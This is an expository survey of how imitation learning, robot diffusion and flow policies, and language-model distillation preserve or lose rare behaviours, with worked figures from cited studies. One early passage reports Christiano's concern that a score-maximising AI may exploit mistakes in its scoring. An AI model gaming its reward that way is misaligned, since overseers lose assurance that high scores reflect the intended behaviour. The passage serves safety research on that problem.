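Christiano considers two solutions. One is to maximise a score instead of minimising a divergence. The score could be for outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or for actions, with a rater judging how well they reproduce the intended behaviour. If every standing tower earns one point, the best robot stacks slowly and never fails, which is better than copying the person's success rate.

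Christiano calls maximisation a sensible response, and the only one researchers really understood at the time, but he wants to avoid some of its possible problems. A copycat is attractive because it never does anything its user wouldn't do. A maximiser does whatever scores highest, which may include exploiting a mistake in the scoring.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider a class of possible rewards and look for the policy that minimises the largest shortfall from the demonstrator under any reward in the class. If the class contained every reward between 0 and 1, that shortfall would equal the total variation distance, which can't distinguish a robot that fails 5% of the time from one that always fails. The class therefore has to leave out rewards for things that don't matter, such as finishing in 3 seconds. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also show that the imitator has to try actions in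 its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious, and this takes computation and can be dangerous.

The other solution is to change the demonstrations. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano describes a game between a person, an AI system and an evaluator, which is a second AI system that tries to tell their work apart. The first AI system tries to make its work look like the person's, and the person tries to make their work look like the AI system's while still always completing the task. The person in the block example would slow down to 10 seconds and stop failing. The evaluator could then easily identify a robot that let the pile collapse, so the robot would learn to stack slowly every time. The video game player would stop collecting stars.

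Nobody in this game is rewarded for results in the outside world, and Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. However, the AI system learns only what both players can do in the same way. If the person can move only by walking and the AI system only by crawling, the system doesn't learn to move. Running the game also takes a lot of human labour, and the person needs to understand the basis for the evaluator's judgements, which may require an evaluator that is transparent or provides explanations.

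Meeting halfway also removes good behaviours that the imitator can't copy, such as collecting stars. The person at least knows what they have given up, while an engineer who minimises a divergence may not notice what was lost. Christiano observes in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks their systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways the systems can imitate.

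### Why the direction of KL is not enough to predict the outcome

Reverse KL therefore tends to drop rare behaviours, but not always. It drops the driver's rare route because the imitator can copy the common one, but it keeps the rare collapse in the blocks example because the imitator can copy nothing else. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) appropriately qualifies its description, calling forward KL "typically" mode-covering and reverse KL "often" mode-seeking when a model is not expressive enough.

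Forward KL can also amplify a rare bad behaviour, even when a better imitator is available. Suppose engineers must choose between two cars to imitate the driver who skips 1% of blind-spot checks. One car always checks, and the other checks half the time. Forward KL is infinite for the first car because it never skips a check, and 0.64 for the second, so minimising it selects the car that skips 50% of checks. Reverse KL is 0.01 for the first car and 1.6 for the second, so minimising it selects the safer car.

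Rohatgi and colleagues prove that training on next-token log-likelihood, which minimises forward KL, can produce a poor student even when no action has a probability near zero. In their examples, a student close to the teacher exists, but training produces a different one. The squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) between that student and the teacher grows in proportion to the length of the text until it levels off. They also prove that no training objective that is just a sum of per-token losses can avoid this growth in general.

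The usual ranking of forward and reverse KL can even flip, depending on what the imitator can represent. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated an imitator that had an old behaviour and had to learn a new one, with each behaviour represented by a bell curve. They measured how much overlap with the old behaviour the imitator had lost by the time its overlap with the new one had risen by 0.9. An imitator with one peak lost 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the usual account predicts. An imitator with two peaks lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old behaviour largely intact. The two-peaked imitator could move one peak to the new behaviour without disturbing the other.

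The imitator had the old behaviour from the start, and the forward KL samples came only from the new one, so this result doesn't directly test whether an imitator picks up a rare behaviour from demonstrations. It does help explain why *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes lost modes to reverse KL when a language model can't represent its target, while Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which they treat as minimising reverse KL, preserved existing abilities better than supervised training. Their experiments used Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, which can represent many modes at once. Chen and colleagues traced most of reinforcement learning's advantage to training on text that the model itself had recently written.

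## Behaviours that are rare because their situation is rare

No divergence can preserve a behaviour whose situation never appears in the training data. If one in every thousand requests to a teacher is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 independent requests has about a 37% chance of containing no dangerous ones, and cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 requests. When the sample contains none, the training loss is the same whether the student would refuse every dangerous request or answer them all. Forward KL's infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an action the teacher takes never applies to those requests.

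Most demonstrators face many kinds of rare situation, so a sample of their behaviour will almost certainly miss some. If 100 kinds each make up 0.1% of the demonstrator's requests, a sample of 1,000 requests misses about 37 of the kinds on average. Together those 37 make up 3.7% of future requests, a share statisticians call the *missing mass*.

### A limit on every imitator

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the missing mass to prove how much an imitator must lose in the worst case. The proof uses a task with one common situation and several rare ones. Each rare situation comes up with probability 1/(N + 1) at every step, where N is the number of demonstrations. This frequency is the hardest for an imitator, because more common situations nearly always appear in the demonstrations and less common ones seldom come up afterwards.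 The demonstrator's action earns one point and leads to a new random situation. Any other action leads to a dead end that earns nothing for the rest of the run. The right action is chosen at random for each situation and step, so an imitator can't work it out from other examples.

An imitator has to guess when it reaches a situation that is missing from its data. With S situations and N demonstrations, the chance of a wrong guess at each step is roughly proportional to S/N. A run has H steps, and a wrong guess loses about half the run's points on average, so the expected loss is at least proportional to S × H²/N, up to the maximum of H points. With 1,000 demonstrations, ten rare situations and two possible actions, the imitator loses about 9 of the 100 points in a 100-step run and about 33 of the 200 points in a 200-step run.

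This limit applies to every learning algorithm, whichever divergence it minimises. It even applies to methods such as DAgger, in which the imitator can ask the demonstrator what to do during N practice runs. The imitator learns nothing useful from the rest of a run after one wrong action, so it learns most by acting as the demonstrator would, which produces the same data as N recordings of the demonstrator.

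On real tasks, the loss usually grows more slowly than H². Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the H² growth depends on the imitator having to learn a separate rule for each step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the imitator can represent that single rule, the loss from behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H. The imitator can then also use an example from step 3 to learn what to do at step 90.

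Neural networks share parameters between situations, so they can often do better than guess in situations they have never seen. A network may refuse a new kind of dangerous request because it resembles others the network learned to refuse. But shared parameters also let training on common situations affect what the network does in rare ones.

### Each behaviour counts in proportion to its share of the data

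Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, treat the demonstrator's policy as a set of k behaviours, each used in its own set of situations. Let ρ_i be the fraction of recorded situation-action pairs that belong to behaviour i. Grouping the terms of the behaviour-cloning loss by behaviour gives

L = ρ_1 L_1 + ρ_2 L_2 + … + ρ_k L_k,

where L_i is the average forward KL in the situations that belong to behaviour i. A behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the data therefore has a weight of 0.001.

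No term can be negative, so the largest possible L_i is L/ρ_i. If a student's overall loss is 0.01 and dangerous requests make up 0.1% of the data, its loss on those requests could be as high as 10. At that loss, the student would refuse a dangerous request with probability e^−10, or about one time in 22,000.

The weights don't matter if the imitator can fit every behaviour separately, because it can then reduce every term to zero. Parekh and colleagues also worked out the opposite extreme, an imitator with one adjustable number, θ. Its average action is θ multiplied by a number that describes the situation. If behaviour i needs the value θ_i, and the situations are on a comparable scale, training gives

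θ = ρ_1 θ_1 + ρ_2 θ_2 + … + ρ_k θ_k.

Suppose the common behaviour needs θ = 1 and makes up 99% of the data, while the rare one needs θ = −1. Training sets θ to 0.98, so the robot moves the wrong way whenever it should use the rare behaviour. Reweighting the data can't fix this, because the imitator can't treat the two situations differently. Equal weights, for example, would set θ to 0, which is wrong for both.

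Parekh and colleagues then trained neural networks in CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. In one experiment, the arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of the table. In the other, it moved a slider if a light was off and opened a drawer if the light was on. The balanced datasets had 21 demonstrations for each block position and 15 each for the slider and drawer tasks. The researchers reduced one behaviour at a time, to 9 demonstrations for a block position or 10 for the slider or drawer task, while keeping the total number of demonstrations the same. They trained ten policies on each dataset and ran each policy 100 times. In all five cases, the scarce behaviour succeeded significantly less often than under balanced training.

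### Reweighting schemes and their mistakes

The simplest remedy is to give every behaviour the same weight. Parekh and colleagues did this by repeating the scarce demonstrations. In four of five cases, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained on balanced data. They did worse at picking up the block on the right, where a switch often obstructs the arm. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since repeating nine demonstrations adds no new ways around the switch. Equal weighting also doesn't account for how much accuracy each behaviour needs. Throwing a ball at a moving target takes more precision than dropping it into a large bin.

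The other schemes compare each behaviour's loss with a reference loss and give more weight to the behaviours whose loss exceeds the reference by the most. The *zero-reference* scheme sets every reference to zero, so it favours the behaviours with the highest loss. *Re-Mix*, an earlier method, first trains a policy on the original data and uses that policy's losses as the references. Parekh and colleagues propose a *meta-gradient* method, which searches for the weights that make each behaviour's loss as low as possible and uses that lowest loss as the reference.

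Re-Mix worked fairly well when all the demonstrations were good. With 10 demonstrations of the slider and 20 of the drawer, it made the robot significantly better at moving the slider but significantly worse at opening the drawer. The researchers then made a third of the demonstrations poor, and success rates after Re-Mix fell in all five cases, significantly in four. The next table shows the share of total weight each scheme put on poor demonstrations in a similar test.

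| Scheme | Picking up the block | Slider and drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33% | 33% |
| Zero reference | 50% | 52% |
| Re-Mix | 53% | 50% |
| Meta-gradient | 6% | 6% |

The meta-gradient policies were significantly better than the zero-reference ones at all three block positions, and better than the Re-Mix ones at two. The schemes didn't differ significantly on the slider and drawer.

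The meta-gradient method gave the poor demonstrations little weight because it estimated that they were harder to fit. Difficulty of fit measures consistency, so the method would probably not detect a demonstrator who takes the same shortcut every time. The estimates are also questionable. In the block experiment, the estimated minimum losses were 1.89 for poor demonstrations and 1.51 for good ones, but the Re-Mix reference policy had losses of 0.52 for poor demonstrations and 0.93 for good ones. Unless the two methods measured loss differently, the search didn't find the true minimum.

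In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) found stronger evidence for a reference policy. In their example, one group of recordings is so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90. On a second group, the policy being trained has a loss of 0.60, and a reference policy has already reached 0.50. A scheme based only on the highest loss puts all its weight on the noisy group, while one that uses the reference puts it on the second. They tested this with 9,500 recordings of seven kinds of task on real robots. The average success rate was 76.2% with a reference policy and 72.4% without one. On the worst task, the rates were 68.5% and 54.2%. Sampling each task in proportion to its number of recordings gave an average of 64.1%.

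The two studies are compatible if Re-Mix fails when bad data is easy to fit. A reference policy helps training ignore recordings that no policy can fit. But in the block experiment, Re-Mix's reference policy fitted the poor demonstrations better than the good ones, so Re-Mix treated the poor ones as worth learning.

### Ten tasks with 46 to 5 demonstrations

In Parekh and colleagues' experiments, the common behaviours appeared only two or three times as often as the rare ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, tested a larger imbalance on ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for robot arms. Their full dataset has 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task, or 435 in total. Their *long-tailed* dataset has 46 demonstrations of the most common task, moving a bowl onto a plate, but 5 of putting a wine bottle on a rack. They trained MiniVLA, a model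 that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and that had already learned 90 other LIBERO tasks.

The average success rate was about 52% with the full dataset and 26.5% with the long-tailed one. Success at putting a bowl on top of a cabinet, which had 8 demonstrations instead of 47, fell from 52% to zero. But the long-tailed dataset is also smaller, with only 154 demonstrations, so not all of the decline is due to imbalance. Even the most common task, which kept all 46 of its demonstrations, fell from 79% to 57%.

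Zhu and colleagues first tried resampling, drawing each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is its number of demonstrations. Setting q = 1 keeps the original proportions, and q = 0 would make all the tasks equally common. Success rates were 25.1% at both q = 0.75 and q = 0.5, and 27.1% at q = 0.25. At q = 0.25, the wine-rack task made up about 8% of training instead of 3%, but it still had only the same five demonstrations.

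To find out what was going wrong, the researchers divided each attempt into two stages, approaching the object and carrying out the rest of the task, and compared failure rates on the seven rarer tasks. Training on the long-tailed dataset made failure during the approach about 4 times as likely, and failure after a successful approach about 1.6 times as likely. They concluded that scarce data mainly damages the model's spatial reasoning.

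These ratios exaggerate the difference between the two phases, because a failure rate that starts at 51% can't quadruple. Approach failures rose from an average of 13% to 44%, and later failures rose from 51% to 81% of the attempts that got that far, so both increased by about 30 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues' proposed remedy, *Approaching-Phase Augmentation*, is better evidence for their diagnosis. It takes recordings of the arm approaching an object in a common task and replaces the object with one from a rare task. The robot then sees examples of reaching for a wine bottle in places where the original data had only bowls. The researchers labelled the new recordings "approach the [object]" and rewrote the other instructions to begin with the same words.

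Adding six such recordings per task raised average success from 26.5% to 36.1%. Adding nine raised it only to 32.0%, perhaps because the new recordings never show the rest of the task. The new recordings alone gave 26.9%, and the rewritten instructions alone gave 26.0%. On a real robot arm with six tasks, the full method raised success from 39.1% to 54.1%. The method works because reaching for a bottle is much like reaching for a bowl, so engineers need to know which part of a common behaviour also suits the rare situation.

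### Falling back on the common task

A policy that hasn't learned a rare behaviour still has to act when the rare situation arises. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what such a policy does in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*. Their setup had two objects, one on each side of a container, and a written instruction told the robot which to pick up. The researchers trained policies on datasets with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as many demonstrations of the common task as of the rare one. They then gave each policy the rare task's instruction and measured how much probability it assigned to moving towards each object.

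As the data became more unbalanced, the policies favoured the common task's object more strongly and started by moving towards it more often. Hiding the parts of the image that mattered for the rare task strengthened this preference. The preference switched sides when the researchers swapped the two objects' roles, so it wasn't just a tendency to move left. The researchers had created the imbalance by removing demonstrations of the rare task, so the test doesn't separate the effect of greater imbalance from the effect of fewer rare-task examples.

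In this experiment, the policy replaced the rare behaviour with one the demonstrator often used in a different situation. A student that failed to recognise a dangerous request might likewise answer it helpfully, as it does nearly every other request.

Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by making the policy rely more on the relevant parts of the image. During training, their method hides the 10% of image patches that appear most relevant to both the instruction and the action. It makes one prediction from the full image and one from the masked image, subtracts 0.3 times the second from the first, and trains the policy so that the difference matches the demonstrated action. The policy can reduce this loss by basing its action on what the mask hides. The weight on this part of the loss rises from zero for the most common task to one for the rarest.

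On Zhu and colleagues' long-tailed dataset, the method raised MiniVLA's average success from 40.8% to 53.0%, compared with 44.8% for Approaching-Phase Augmentation. Zhu and colleagues measured 26.5% with the same model and data before any remedy, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. The three most common tasks gained about 14 percentage points on average, and the three rarest gained about 7. Success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from zero to 2.4%, compared with 26.2% for a model trained on the full dataset. The most common task improved by nearly 12 points even though its weight on the new loss was zero, so part of the benefit must come from something other than correcting the bias against rare tasks.

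### What reweighting does to the target

Reweighting changes which distribution the imitator copies. If each recorded action a has weight w(a) in some situation, the policy that minimises the weighted loss there is

q(a) = w(a) p(a) / Σ w(b) p(b),

where the sum covers all the actions b. If every action in the situation has the same weight, the weights cancel and the target is still p, which is why extra copies of dangerous requests don't change the reply that the student should learn.

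If the weights depend on the action, they change the target, as when extra copies of the driver's skipped check made the car skip more often. Weighting the driver's two actions by the inverse of their frequency would raise the 1% habit to 50%, whether that habit was a skipped check or a second look over the shoulder. Similarly, the poor demonstrations in the CALVIN experiments started from the same kinds of situation as the good ones, so when Re-Mix raised their weight from 33% to 53%, the robot was in effect copying a demonstrator who performed poorly more often.

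Weights that depend only on the situation can also change behaviour if the imitator can't tell situations apart. Suppose that at night a car's camera can't distinguish a crouching pedestrian from a rubbish bag, and that one such shape in 1,000 is a pedestrian. The driver can tell them apart and brakes only for pedestrians. An imitator that copied the driver as closely as the camera allows would brake for 0.1% of the shapes. Giving the pedestrian examples 100 times as much weight as the others would raise that to 100/(100 + 999), or about 9%, so the car would brake more often for both pedestrians and rubbish bags. That may be a sensible trade, but it is a safety decision that can't be made from the driver's recordings.

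Weighting by situation also doesn't remove the demonstrator's mistakes. If one of the five wine-rack demonstrations were clumsy, it would still make up a fifth of the wine-rack examples however many times all five were repeated, and the policy would have more opportunity to learn it. Weighting by quality could address this, but someone would first have to judge the quality of the demonstrations.

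Engineers can limit how far reweighting moves the target. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) does this partly by clipping the weights to a fixed range. With weights between 0.5 and 2, for example, an action with a 1% probability can rise to at most 3.9%.

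## Alternative actions in one situation: what trained robots keep

A rare choice is an uncommon action in a common situation, so the imitator sees many examples of the situation but must learn more than one action for it. A racing car whose steering is modelled as a single bell curve can't do this. Many recent robot policies use generative models that can, and their results show whether being able to represent alternative actions is enough to keep them.

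### How diffusion and flow policies work

A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and removes it in several steps until a usable action remains, normally a short sequence of movements. *Flow policies* do much the same with a simpler training rule, which Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out. Training takes a recorded action a, draws noise z and mixes the two:

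x = t · a + (1 − t) · z,

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. From x, t and the observation, a network learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action, with squared error as the loss. To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

Training with squared error usually makes an imitator average alternative actions, which is how it ends up driving into the obstacle between two routes. A flow policy also averages, but only over the actions that could have produced the current noisy action. Early on, the noisy action is nearly all noise, and the prediction points between the routes. Later, it is close to one route, and the prediction follows that route alone. The starting noise therefore determines which route the robot takes. *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a perfectly learned flow, the share of starting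 noise that leads to each mode equals that mode's probability, so an action with a 1% probability would get 1% of the noise.

The training loss is another reason to expect a policy to keep alternative actions. For diffusion models, the loss is a reweighted bound on the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, so it is closely related to forward KL, which heavily penalises omitting any of them. Policies do sometimes keep the alternatives. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) ran a flow policy 100 times on a simulated navigation task with four routes, and it took the routes 20, 24, 29 and 24 times.

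### One recorded action per observation

Policies trained on real robot data often lose the demonstrator's alternative actions. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trace this to the way engineers record demonstrations. A recording pairs each observation with whatever the demonstrator did next. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each observation comes with only one action, even if the demonstrator could have chosen another. The policy with the lowest possible diffusion loss reproduces that action at each recorded observation, whatever noise it starts from, and so loses the demonstrator's other options.

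If the demonstrator goes left in one image and right in a nearly identical one, the recording also doesn't show whether the choice was random or depended on the small difference between the images. A large network trained on little data tends to learn that the choice depends on the difference.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, found an extreme case of memorisation. They used 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position, to train a robot to grasp a cup. When they showed the policy pictures of a cat and a dog, it still produced a movement almost identical to one in the training data. They consider memorisation useful when data are scarce. On small datasets, a lookup table of recorded movements performed about as well as the diffusion policy.

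Chew Chia and colleagues built an artificial task to isolate the effect of recording only one action per observation. The task had 16-dimensional observations and four equally common modes. They fixed the dataset at 1,000 samples and varied k, the number of actions recorded per observation. The three datasets had 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten each, and 10 with 100 each. They drew 1,000 actions from each policy at each observation they tested and measured the entropy of its choice between the four modes. The entropy was scaled so that 0 means the policy always chose the same mode and 1 means it split its choices evenly.

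At the training observations, entropy rose from 0 with one action per observation to 1 with 100. All three policies memorised their data, but the data with more actions per observation contained more of the demonstrator's alternatives. Sampling more often didn't make up for the missing alternatives. With one action per observation (k = 1), 100 draws produced barely more of the modes than 10 did.

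The result follows from a bound. Let A be the Wasserstein distance between the policy's actions and the stored ones, and B the distance between the stored actions and the demonstrator's. The policy's distance from the demonstrator then lies between B − A and B + A. Memorisation makes A small, so such a policy can improve only if B is reduced by storing a more representative set of actions.

With 100,000 samples, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the other two. It had learned the four modes by combining evidence from neighbouring observations, and no longer repeated its training actions. Recording several actions per observation therefore helps mainly when data are sparse. Chew Chia and colleagues believe that robot datasets of typical size are sparse or nearly so, but they leave open whether the same is true of the data used to train the largest robot models.

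### What memorisation does to a one per cent action

The four modes in that test were equally common, so it doesn't show what happens to a rare action, but a simple case can be calculated. Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 1% of the time in every state, and the imitator perfectly memorises one recorded action per state. The imitator will then take the rare action every time in about 1% of the recorded states and never in the rest. Its overall rate is still about 1%, but its policy is wrong in every state. If the rare action is skipping a check before a lane change, a tester who repeated one recorded lane change 1,000 times would see the check skipped either every time or never.

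If engineers query the demonstrator 100 times in the same state, the chance that the rare action appears at least once is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

In the other 37% of states, the imitator still never takes the rare action. In the states where the action does appear, the imitator takes it about 1.6% of the time on average, which is reasonably close to the demonstrator's rate. With ten queries per state, engineers would observe the action in only 10% of states, and the imitator would then take it at least 10% of the time there. They would need about 460 queries for a 99% chance of observing it in a given state. Engineers can query a motion planner or a language model that many times in the same state, but they can't do this with a human driver on a real road.

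### Alternatives lost despite balanced data

Better data might not be enough to preserve alternative actions. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion policies, each from a different random starting point, on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The block started half a turn from its target, so the robot could push it either clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers paired every demonstration with its mirror image in the same training batch, so both directions appeared equally often. On average, each policy pushed in its more common direction 97.6% of the time, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 runs. The more common direction differed between policies, so the task itself didn't favour one.

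To test whether the diffusion method was at fault, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal noise-removal rule directly from the demonstrations. This rule produced both directions about equally often, but the trained networks had failed to learn it. When the researchers varied the noisy input along the line between the two modes, the ideal rule's prediction changed by 4.29 units and the trained networks' by only 0.24.

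They attribute the failure to the random pairing of actions with noise during training. Robot actions have few dimensions and lie close together, so adding noise makes the two modes overlap, and the best prediction is then near their average. The network has to learn to separate the modes again as the noise falls. If it learns this only weakly, a small accidental bias sends nearly every run to the same mode.

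The proposed remedy is to match actions with noise inside each batch to minimise the total distance between them. Similar actions then tend to get similar noise, and nobody has to label the modes. The next table compares ordinary training with noise matching. Success on Push-T is the percentage of the target that the block covers.

| Task (number of modes) | Least-used mode, ordinary | Least-used mode, matched | Success, ordinary | Success, matched |
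|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (2) | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks (2) | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread (2) | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place shoe (4) | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code (4) | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate (2) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Humanoid, can to bin (2) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Matching restored modes that never appeared in ordinary runs, but the success rate fell on five of the seven tasks, partly because of the restored modes. In the QR-code task, the robot succeeded on only 40% of the attempts that used the restored mode. The humanoid results are weaker evidence than the Push-T results because they come from one trained policy per method.

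Random pairing doesn't always cause collapse. Chew Chia and colleagues also used it, and their policy with 100 actions per observation kept all four modes. Sparse recordings and incomplete learning are probably separate causes of collapse, and either could eliminate a rare choice.

Noise matching may also start too late to preserve a rare choice. Zhang and colleagues switch it on once the policy reaches 60% on the task, provided that every mode still appears in test runs. Someone has to recognise the modes to check this, even though the training needs no labels. Fifty test runs would often miss a mode with a 1% share even if the policy had preserved that share exactly.

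### One good action is enough for a single run

Diffusion and flow policies became popular partly because engineers believed that capturing several alternative actions for the same situation made robots more successful. Pan and colleagues tested this on 28 common benchmarks by comparing flow policies with regression policies, which give one fixed action per observation, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and flow policies were clearly better only on a few that needed high precision, such as inserting a part.

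Multiple modes in the actions didn't explain the remaining gap. When Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from flow policies in deliberately ambiguous situations, the samples formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 samples into one action, which would fail if some went left and some right, lowered success only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task. Flow policies also kept their advantage on tool hanging, 72% to 64%, when the demonstrator was deterministic.

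One deterministic policy performed as well as the flow policies. It makes a first guess and refines it once, and it was trained with noise added to the input of the second step. Pan and colleagues conclude that reproducing the demonstrator's distribution is the least important reason for the flow policies' success.

A policy can vary its behaviour across runs even if it has only one action for each situation. In a simulated kitchen where the robot can do several jobs in any order, deterministic policies finished the jobs in about as many different orders as flow policies did. They had learned to switch abruptly between orders when the observation changed slightly. A researcher who counted orders over 1,000 runs might wrongly conclude that the policy had kept alternative actions for the same situation.

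Keeping only one of the demonstrator's actions is often fine for a robot that gets one attempt and isn't trained further. It can even be safer, because a robot that keeps only the common action never skips a check that the demonstrator occasionally skipped. But average success on these benchmarks is a poor measure of whether a policy has lost a useful action that the demonstrator took 1% of the time.

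### Coverage for later search and learning

Many policies do get further training. In reinforcement learning, a robot typically tries actions from its current policy and repeats those that earn more reward, so it can't easily learn from an action it never tries. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, therefore ask that the imitator's probability for every action in every situation satisfy

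q(a) ≥ γ · p(a)

for some γ above zero. They call this *demonstrator action coverage*. The imitator then needs at most 1/γ times as many tries as the demonstrator to produce a given action. With γ = 0.1, a 1% action keeps a probability of at least 0.1% and turns up about once in 1,000 tries instead of once in 100.

Behaviour cloning can fail this condition completely. If it copies the recorded frequencies, it assigns probability zero to any action missing from the data. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, the imitator has at least a 50% chance of lacking an action it needs to come within ε of the demonstrator's reward. More practice doesn't help, because the imitator never tries the missing action.

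Adding a small chance of a random action everywhere restores coverage, but it also causes mistakes in situations where the demonstrator's behaviour is clear. To keep performance close to behaviour cloning, engineers have to make that chance so small that missing actions take very long to find. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. If the demonstrator took action a in n(a) of n visits to a situation, and A actions are possible, they estimate its probability as

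(n(a) + 1) / (n + A).

If a demonstrator faces a situation with two possible actions ten times and never takes the second, that action's estimated probability is 1/12, or about 8%. If the demonstrator takes it ten times in 1,000 visits, the estimate is 1.1%. The method mixes a small amount of this estimate into the behaviour-cloning policy. Proofs show that the mixture keeps behaviour cloning's performance guarantee and that no method with the same guarantee can provide much better coverage.

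One method for robots with continuous movements trains a group of networks on different resamples of the data, then makes the policy more varied by adding noise to the recorded actions where the networks disagree. On 16 simulated tasks, this policy initially succeeded about as often as behaviour cloning (23.5% compared with 22.2%). The robot then used a scoring function, trained on 2,000 practice runs, to choose the highest-scoring of several actions drawn at each step. This raised success to 63.4% for the varied policy and 36.3% for behaviour cloning. On a lifting task, behaviour cloning alone succeeded 68% of the time. Success rose above 81% when the robot chose between the varied policy's actions, whichever policy had collected the practice runs. It fell to 29% when the varied policy collected the practice runs and the robot chose between the behaviour-cloning policy's actions.

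Chew Chia and colleagues tested the same idea against their own method in a simulated truck-unloading task. A robot arm with a suction gripper had to move four boxes onto a conveyor belt, and the demonstrator was a motion planner that considered possible grasps in random order. They recorded one dataset in the ordinary way, with one action per observation. For the other, they used *vine sampling*, querying the planner ten times at each of a random 10% of time steps. Both datasets had 370,000 samples. In one example state, ten actions sampled from the policy trained on vine data covered three of the four available grasps, while ten from the policy trained on ordinary data all used the same grasp.

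The researchers then added a search that simulated several candidate actions and carried out the best. The vine policy with 10 candidates did far better than the ordinary policy with 100. They also retrained each policy repeatedly on the results of its own search. The vine policy became faster at unloading, but its success rate fell slightly in later rounds. The ordinary policy succeeded more often but barely got faster, probably because its candidates were too similar for the search to find a better one.

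Wagenmaker and colleagues' method helped little here, and without search it succeeded far less often than the ordinary policy. Adding noise to one grasp doesn't produce a grasp on a different box. Chew Chia and colleagues also used the method's default settings on a much larger dataset than it was designed for, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it. Collecting the data with vine sampling took about 30 times as much computing.

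Coverage includes the demonstrator's bad actions as well as the good ones. It is useful if a later stage can separate the two. The truck simulator detects collisions, so the search can discard a clumsy grasp. But skipping a blind-spot check usually doesn't cause a collision, so a search that simulated the next few seconds would nearly always rate it as harmless, and perhaps as slightly faster. If the later stage can't detect a bad action, or there is no later stage, an imitator with good coverage will keep skipping checks.

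### Keeping alternatives only where they matter

Jia and colleagues' MARS Policy tries to combine the reliability of a single action with the variety of several. It adds randomness only at points where the demonstrations diverge, such as a junction. Its starting point is

(1 − w) · recent movements + w · noise,

where a small network sets w between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the action. Training raises w where demonstrations with similar histories continue differently, and otherwise lets it fall. The policy also takes fewer computing steps when w is low.

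Jia and colleagues report that, on four real-robot tasks, MARS improved average success by 16.67% over ordinary flow matching and cut the time to compute an action from about 28 milliseconds to 5. On most of these tasks, MARS used the modes at least as evenly as flow matching did. When demonstrations were few or training went on too long, flow matching drifted towards one mode, while MARS kept both.

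Those demonstrations were split evenly between the modes. MARS measures divergence by the average difference between neighbouring demonstrations, and a rare choice adds little to that average. If two actions are a distance d apart, the average difference is 0.5d for an even split but 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × d, or about 0.02d, when one action has a probability of 1%. MARS would probably treat such a point as nearly deterministic and might lose the rare action.

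Ma and colleagues did test an uncommon mode, training flow policies on 100 demonstrations of which only 10 showed it. Their method, MOSS, gives each labelled mode its own region of starting noise, so an operator can request a mode by drawing noise from its region. When they requested the minority mode, the robot followed it more than 90% of the time. In principle, an engineer could use MOSS to teach a robot a rare action and decide separately how often the robot should take it. But somebody has to label the modes before training, so the method can't isolate a habit that nobody has noticed in the recordings.

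## How language-model distillation treats unlikely outputs

Language models can represent alternative actions more easily than the robots can. At every step, a language model calculates a score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, so it can easily give one token 99% and another 1%. Whether a student learns the 1% depends largely on three choices engineers make when setting up the distillation.

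How distillation treats unlikely outputs depends partly on the direction of the KL divergence, which determines how heavily the student is penalised for dropping one of the teacher's tokens or adding its own. It also depends on which model generates the training text. In *off-policy* distillation the teacher generates it, and in *on-policy* distillation the student generates it and the teacher scores it. Engineers also decide how much of the teacher's distribution to compare at each position: the whole vocabulary, the few most likely tokens, or only the token that appears in the text.

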